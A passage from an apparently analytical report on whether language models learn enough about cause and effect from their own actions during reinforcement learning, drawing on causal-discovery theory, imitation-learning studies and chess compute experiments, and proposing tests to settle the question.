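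A cleaner comparison would use rollouts that are identical up to some point and then differ in a single command. The trees in Vijaya Kumar and colleagues' system contain many such points, wherever a branch splits. The repeated calls before a split are useful for this comparison because they keep the conditions the same for the different calls that follow. But the system uses the trees only to save time, and the training methods in these experiments don't compare the branches at each split. Even if they did, later commands can also differ, so the final reward wouldn't isolate the effect of one command unless many rollouts continued from each branch.

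When Microsoft AI fine-tuned a model on rollouts from its own earlier training, adding different tasks helped more than adding further rollouts of the same tasks, for the same number of tokens. However, the model was trained by imitation, which doesn't compare successes with failures, so the result may understate the value of repeated attempts in reinforcement learning.

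## Is a small share of tokens too little experience of intervention?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, set out much of the sceptical view in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He thinks a model of the world has to predict what will happen, and that people and animals acquire one by doing things and seeing the results, whereas language models learn from examples of what people said and did. "They don't have the ability to predict what will happen," he told Patel. Silver and Sutton add in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a system which can't test inherited assumptions against reality will only repeat existing human knowledge.

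Together with the counts in the previous sections, this gives the following argument:

1. To learn what its actions cause, a system has to act and observe the results.
2. Pretraining text only shows a model what other people said and did.
3. Reinforcement learning lets the model act and observe, but its actions and observations amount to a tiny fraction of the pretraining tokens.
4. The model therefore has too little experience of intervening.

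The documented runs support the claim that the fraction is tiny. But a small share shows that a model has too little experience only if we also assume that the experience it needs grows with the amount of text it has read. Sutton's objection doesn't depend on this assumption, because it concerns the kind of learning. When Patel asked why developers couldn't build on language models, Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers get locked into it. He also distinguished mathematics, where a proof follows from its assumptions by computation, from learning about the world, where a learner has to discover what its actions do.

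Silver and Sutton compare amounts of experience and human data using AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more, a thousand for each human one. They expect experience to outgrow human data in a similar way elsewhere. However, this ratio covers only proofs, not all the text a model has read. The example also doesn't show how much experience was necessary, only what a lot of it made possible.

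The share of tokens is a poor measure of whether a model has enough experience of intervention. Suppose two models each take 100 million actions, one after reading 15 trillion tokens and the other after reading 30 trillion. The second model's share is half as large, but it has acted just as often. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to use no pretraining, according to its investors Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. After a single action, its system would have learned almost nothing, but the ratio of actions to pretraining tokens would be infinite.

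The share could still matter if training on more text weakened what a model learns by acting. Sutton points out that training a network on something new often damages what it learned earlier. But reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so this kind of damage would mainly affect what the model learned from text.

### How many experiments are enough?

Research on causal discovery, the inference of causes from data, is a better guide to sufficiency because it establishes how many experiments a problem requires. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012; first presented in 2005) proves that log₂(N) + 1 experiments always suffice to find out which of N variables directly influence which others. In each experiment, the researcher sets any chosen variables at random, independently of each other, and observes the rest.

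The proof examines the variables in pairs. Setting caching at random on a group of servers shows whether caching affects response time. If it doesn't, either response time affects caching, for instance because engineers switch caching on for slow servers, or the two have no direct link. Observing both variables without setting either can distinguish these cases, as long as the data also include the server's age and any other common cause. So each pair needs one experiment that sets exactly one of the two variables, and a second that sets either neither variable or only the other one.

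A few experiments can cover every pair at once. Number the variables in binary, and in the first experiment set those whose first digit is 1, in the second those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables have different numbers, so they differ in at least one digit, and the corresponding experiment sets one of them but not the other. For 1,000 variables, ten digits are enough, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Adding one round of pure observation gives

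log₂(1,000) + 1 ≈ 11 experiments.

Eberhardt and his colleagues also give a slightly tighter bound of 10, because the round of observation is needed only when N is an exact power of two.

These figures depend on setting about half the variables at once. An experimenter who sets only one at a time may need N − 1 = 999 experiments. If each experiment can set at most *k* variables, the number is

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂(k),

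or 249 + 250 = 499 for k = 4. A command that edits a line or two of code is closer to these cases than to one that randomises 500 settings.

The theorem also makes assumptions that rarely hold in practice. The experimenter has to know what the variables are and be able to set them. No hidden factor may influence two of them, and there must be no feedback, in which a variable affects itself through others. Even a simple web server has feedback, since slow responses make users reload the page, which slows the server further.

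The most unrealistic assumption is probably unlimited data. Each "experiment" in the theorem reveals exactly which variables are statistically related, while a real one must estimate this from many runs. Measuring a setting's effect on the crash rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes up to 10,000 runs, half with the setting on and half off. Ten experiments of that size would take 100,000 commands, or 1 to 3% of the actions estimated for Amazon's three agentic stages. But finding direct influences can require comparisons that hold many other variables fixed, and just 30 yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations, too many for any training run to try.

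*Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) relaxes some of these conditions. The experimenter sets one randomly chosen variable at a time, and hidden common causes are allowed as long as every real effect is large enough to detect. If each variable is linked to a fixed fraction of the others, the expected fraction of causal links whose direction the method gets wrong falls in proportion to 1/N. If each variable has only a few links however large the system is, this error is not guaranteed to shrink towards zero, although it becomes more predictable as the system grows. Each variable has a fixed probability of being tested, so the number of experiments grows in proportion to the number of variables.

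None of these results involves the amount of text a model has read. The number of interventions needed depends on how many unknown relations there are, how clearly each effect shows, and how much a learner can carry over from one system to another. Suppose each of the 94,044 repositories behind Microsoft AI's software problems had 1,000 relevant variables of its own and took 100,000 commands to understand. If the model carried nothing over between repositories, it would need 9.4 billion commands, more than 20 times the highest estimate for 1,000 steps of Microsoft's agentic training. If most of what it learned in one repository also applied to the others, a small fraction of that could be enough.

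### Learning from other people's experiments

The theorem doesn't require the learner to run the experiments itself. If an engineer switches caching on for randomly chosen servers and reports the response times, readers can draw the same conclusion. Pretraining text includes many reports of controlled experiments, such as clinical trials, in addition to the records of code changes described earlier. Sutton replies that a model trained on such text imitates people who have a model of the world, without acquiring one itself. But a system that predicts a paper's results section from its methods section is also predicting what happened, at least when it hasn't seen the paper before.

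A record of actions can nevertheless be misleading if it leaves out why the person chose them. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from recordings sees each box opened equally often, and a prize every time. From the recordings alone,

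P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1.

The model then has to choose a box itself, without being told where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random and, following the recordings, becomes certain that it will find the prize there. The correct probability is

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½.

The error comes from the model treating its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. The expert's choice of box 1 was evidence only because the expert knew where the prize was. More recordings wouldn't help, because the expert finds a prize in all of them.

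This problem differs from misreading the caching logs because the model misunderstands what its own action reveals. A similar mistake could easily happen in software work. Suppose an engineer learns from a phone call which of ten servers is faulty and restarts it, but the recording doesn't include the call. A model that imitates such sessions may restart a server at random and assume it has fixed the problem, although it has a 90% chance of being wrong.

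Ortega and colleagues note that the error largely disappears when the observations already contain the information that the expert used. If the server logs identify the faulty machine, the model can use the same evidence as the engineer. The seriousness of the problem for language models therefore depends on how often people's recorded decisions relied on knowledge that is missing from the text. Ortega and colleagues also propose a training method that teaches a model to treat its own actions as interventions.

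A few live actions can correct an error that any number of such recordings would leave in place. If the model opens boxes itself and learns to predict their contents, the first frog disproves its belief that it always finds the prize. The chance of opening 20 boxes without finding a frog is 1 in 1,048,576. This supports the sceptics' view that acting provides something reading may not, but it also suggests that a small amount of acting can be enough.

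It also helps answer the earlier question of whether models gain causal knowledge when they learn to predict the replies to their own commands. During a rollout, the model's choice of command depends only on the text in its context and on random sampling. A hidden fact about the computer can't influence that choice unless it has already affected the text. So, for the same context, the replies that follow a command show what the command does. Learning to predict them is causal learning in the sense used in this report, though only for that environment. In the control experiments, shuffling the observations so that replies no longer matched the actions removed most of the benefit, which fits this explanation.

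Filtering can undo this advantage. Suppose the model opens 100 boxes at random and finds 50 prizes and 50 frogs. If the developers keep only the successful attempts, the remaining recordings show a prize every time, just like the expert's. Developers often select successful rollouts for fine-tuning, as Microsoft AI did when it merged its specialists. Filtering does little harm if the model learns only which actions to take, but it would mislead a model that also learned to predict their results. Meta avoided much of this problem by keeping failed sessions in CWM's training data.

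### Learning to experiment by reading

A model could also learn from text how to experiment, and then find out about a new system by acting on it. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested this, first with small networks trained only by imitation. Each episode involved five variables, A to E, with randomly chosen influences among them. The network could first set each variable once and see how the others changed. It then had to make one particular variable as large as possible.

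An expert program produced the training data by testing each variable, working out the causal structure from the results and then choosing the best intervention. The network learned to reproduce the expert's actions without acting itself. In all the training episodes, variable D had no direct or indirect influence on variable E. Lampinen and colleagues then tested the network on systems in which D was an important cause of E.

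The network came close to the best possible reward on these systems, so it had learned to use the results of its experiments even when they revealed a link that never occurred in training. Lampinen and colleagues also found that its choices matched the expert's more closely than any of the simpler rules they tested, such as repeating whichever earlier action had produced the highest value, or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in each episode, the network tested the right five even in combinations that were missing from the training data. Further tests showed that observation alone wasn't enough, and the network still had to intervene on each new system.

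The expert in these experiments learned about each system only from tests that the network could also see, so the recordings contained all the information it used to make decisions. According to Ortega and colleagues' analysis, imitation is safe under this condition. Many records of human work don't meet it, although a well-written lab report or debugging diary may come close.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and only pretraining. It could apply the strategy to new cases, but only when the prompt contained a few examples of experiments with explanations and reasoning. Explanations also helped the smaller agents, in one case even when the training data alone was consistent with more than one possible cause. This is encouraging for learning from text, which is full of explanations, but it is an early result on small artificial problems,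 and Chinchilla was much weaker than current models.

The result weakens the premise that a system has to act during training to learn how to find causes. It doesn't show that text teaches a model the right causal facts about any particular system, but a model with a good strategy can discover those facts during a task and keep them in its context. Sutton would probably object that the model hasn't really learned them, because its weights stay the same and the next session starts from scratch. Patel suggested in the interview that adjusting within a context should count as learning. That seems reasonable when the question is whether a model can repair an unfamiliar system today, but this kind of learning matters less for knowledge that has to build up over months.

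### More reinforcement learning or more text?

If a small share of reinforcement learning were always enough, developers would gain little by increasing it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026), Shen, Li and colleagues measured the trade-off between pretraining and reinforcement learning in chess, where they could control everything the models had read. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then fine-tuned them on artificial reasoning traces. The models then practised puzzles by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was correct.

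The comparison of budgets covered 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. With a small total budget, using nearly all of it for pretraining gave the best results. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning increased, rising from 5% to 32% for the smallest model. Based on a formula fitted to all the runs, that share is about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model and 28% for the largest one, each at the budget where that size becomes the best choice.

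These are shares of total compute, so 28% corresponds to 39% of pretraining compute, far above the 0.3 to 0.6% estimated for R1-Zero. Applying the chess figure to a frontier language model would be rash, because even the largest budget in the extrapolation, 10²¹ FLOP, is about 1/3,300 of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. The direction of the result is more likely to hold at that scale than the percentage.

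More pretraining also made reinforcement learning more effective. The fitted formula is roughly

score = level set by pretraining + slope × log₁₀(reinforcement learning compute / reference compute).

Every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore adds the same amount to the score. This gain was larger for models pretrained on more games. The team found the same pattern when they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, although that experiment didn't test how best to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If more pretraining text made reinforcement learning less effective, the gain should have shrunk.

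The best division depends on what one measures. The shares above apply to the chance of solving a puzzle at the first attempt. For the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, additional pretraining often helped more. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, found that the best division of compute within reinforcement learning also depends on the measure. With a learned reward model, the training reward was highest when about 44% of the compute went to updating the weights, but accuracy on separate mathematics tests was highest with a larger share.

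These results measure reward, which can rise without better causal knowledge. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves that the chess models already preferred. On hard ones, it strengthened some correct moves that had been very unlikely, but also some wrong ones. Each attempt ended at the first wrong move, so the models never saw how the opponent would punish it. After training, the models did predict the opponent's replies better in their reasoning, which may reflect some knowledge of consequences. But Shen and colleagues didn't test whether the models could predict the effects of moves under unfamiliar rules, which would test causal knowledge more directly.

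### Habits that may not transfer

A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that the actions come from the wrong environments. Most agentic training happens in sandboxes with familiar tools and a clear goal. Even after millions of actions, a model may have learned only a few habits, such as running the tests after an edit or responding to a certain error message with a certain command, and nothing that helps with a power grid or a hospital.

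Sutton's views support this objection. He told Patel that current methods have no reliable way to make a network generalise well, and that researchers adjust their systems until they happen to generalise well. In a later interview, Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. Silver and Sutton also point out that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered board games and video games with clear rewards, but didn't progress to open-ended problems in the real world.

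Some experimental evidence suggests that transfer is limited. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, for example as a question about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. During pretraining, the models saw problems of every difficulty in one setting, but either no problems or a few very simple ones in another. Reinforcement learning then used 200,000 problems, half from each setting.

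When the rare setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skills to it, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems came from that setting. With 1%, they succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two. This supports both sides, since a lot of reinforcement learning can fail when a model lacks the necessary background, but a small amount of pretraining data can be enough to make it work. The models used no tools, so it's uncertain how far the result applies to agents.

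Practice in one program may help with others, because programs share file systems, programming languages and ways of reporting errors. A habit such as checking the result after each change should be useful in many of them. The evidence from the terminal experiments described earlier is mixed. Training only on the replies to a model's own commands helped with some less familiar tasks and hurt with others. The experiments did not test tasks outside a computer, where actions can be slow, expensive or impossible to undo.

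### How to test the two views

If one model trains on live actions and an exact copy trains on recordings of the same sessions, in the same order and with the same rewards and training rule, the two will end up with identical weights. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the computer's replies are live or recorded. Acting can therefore make a difference only because a live learner chooses what to try, based on what it has learned so far.

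The second model should therefore have a different history, such as pretraining on a different sample of the same corpus. The first model would act in the sandbox and learn from the results, and the second would learn from recordings of those sessions. Both would use the same training rule, learning from the rewards and also predicting the replies. The developers would then repeat the experiment with the roles reversed, so that each model learned once from its own choices and once from the other's. They should include failed sessions to avoid the selection problem in the box example. Another copy of each model, trained on ordinary text using the same amount of computation, would show how much either kind of session helps.

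The tests should involve systems that none of the models could have read about. Developers could invent a command-line tool with 20 settings and change how the settings affect one another for each test. Some commands with familiar names should do unfamiliar things, so that "clean", for example, makes a backup and deletes nothing. This would help distinguish models that experiment from those that assume out of habit that the files are gone. Each model should complete a task and also predict the effects of changes it hasn't tried, and the developers should count how many commands it needs before its predictions become accurate.

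If models that learned from their own actions did much better on these unfamiliar systems, the sceptics would have good evidence that reading about actions is a poor substitute for taking them. If models that learned from the recordings did equally well, the number of live actions would matter much less than the number and variety of sessions available. If neither kind of session helped more than ordinary text, that would support the objection that sandboxes teach habits that don't transfer.

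A second experiment could test whether the share itself matters by varying the amount of text and the number of actions separately. Using small models would keep the compute manageable. The table shows the number of actions per million pretraining tokens for each combination.

| Pretraining tokens | 100,000 actions | 1 million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 2 | 20 |
| 500 billion | 0.2 | 2 |

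If a small share is harmful in itself, models in the bottom row should do worse on the unfamiliar systems than those above them, despite taking the same number of actions. The chess results suggest the opposite for reward. If the number of actions matters instead, performance should improve mainly from left to right. With 1,000 invented systems per model and success rates near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The experiment could therefore detect a gap of 5 points fairly reliably but would easily miss one of 2.
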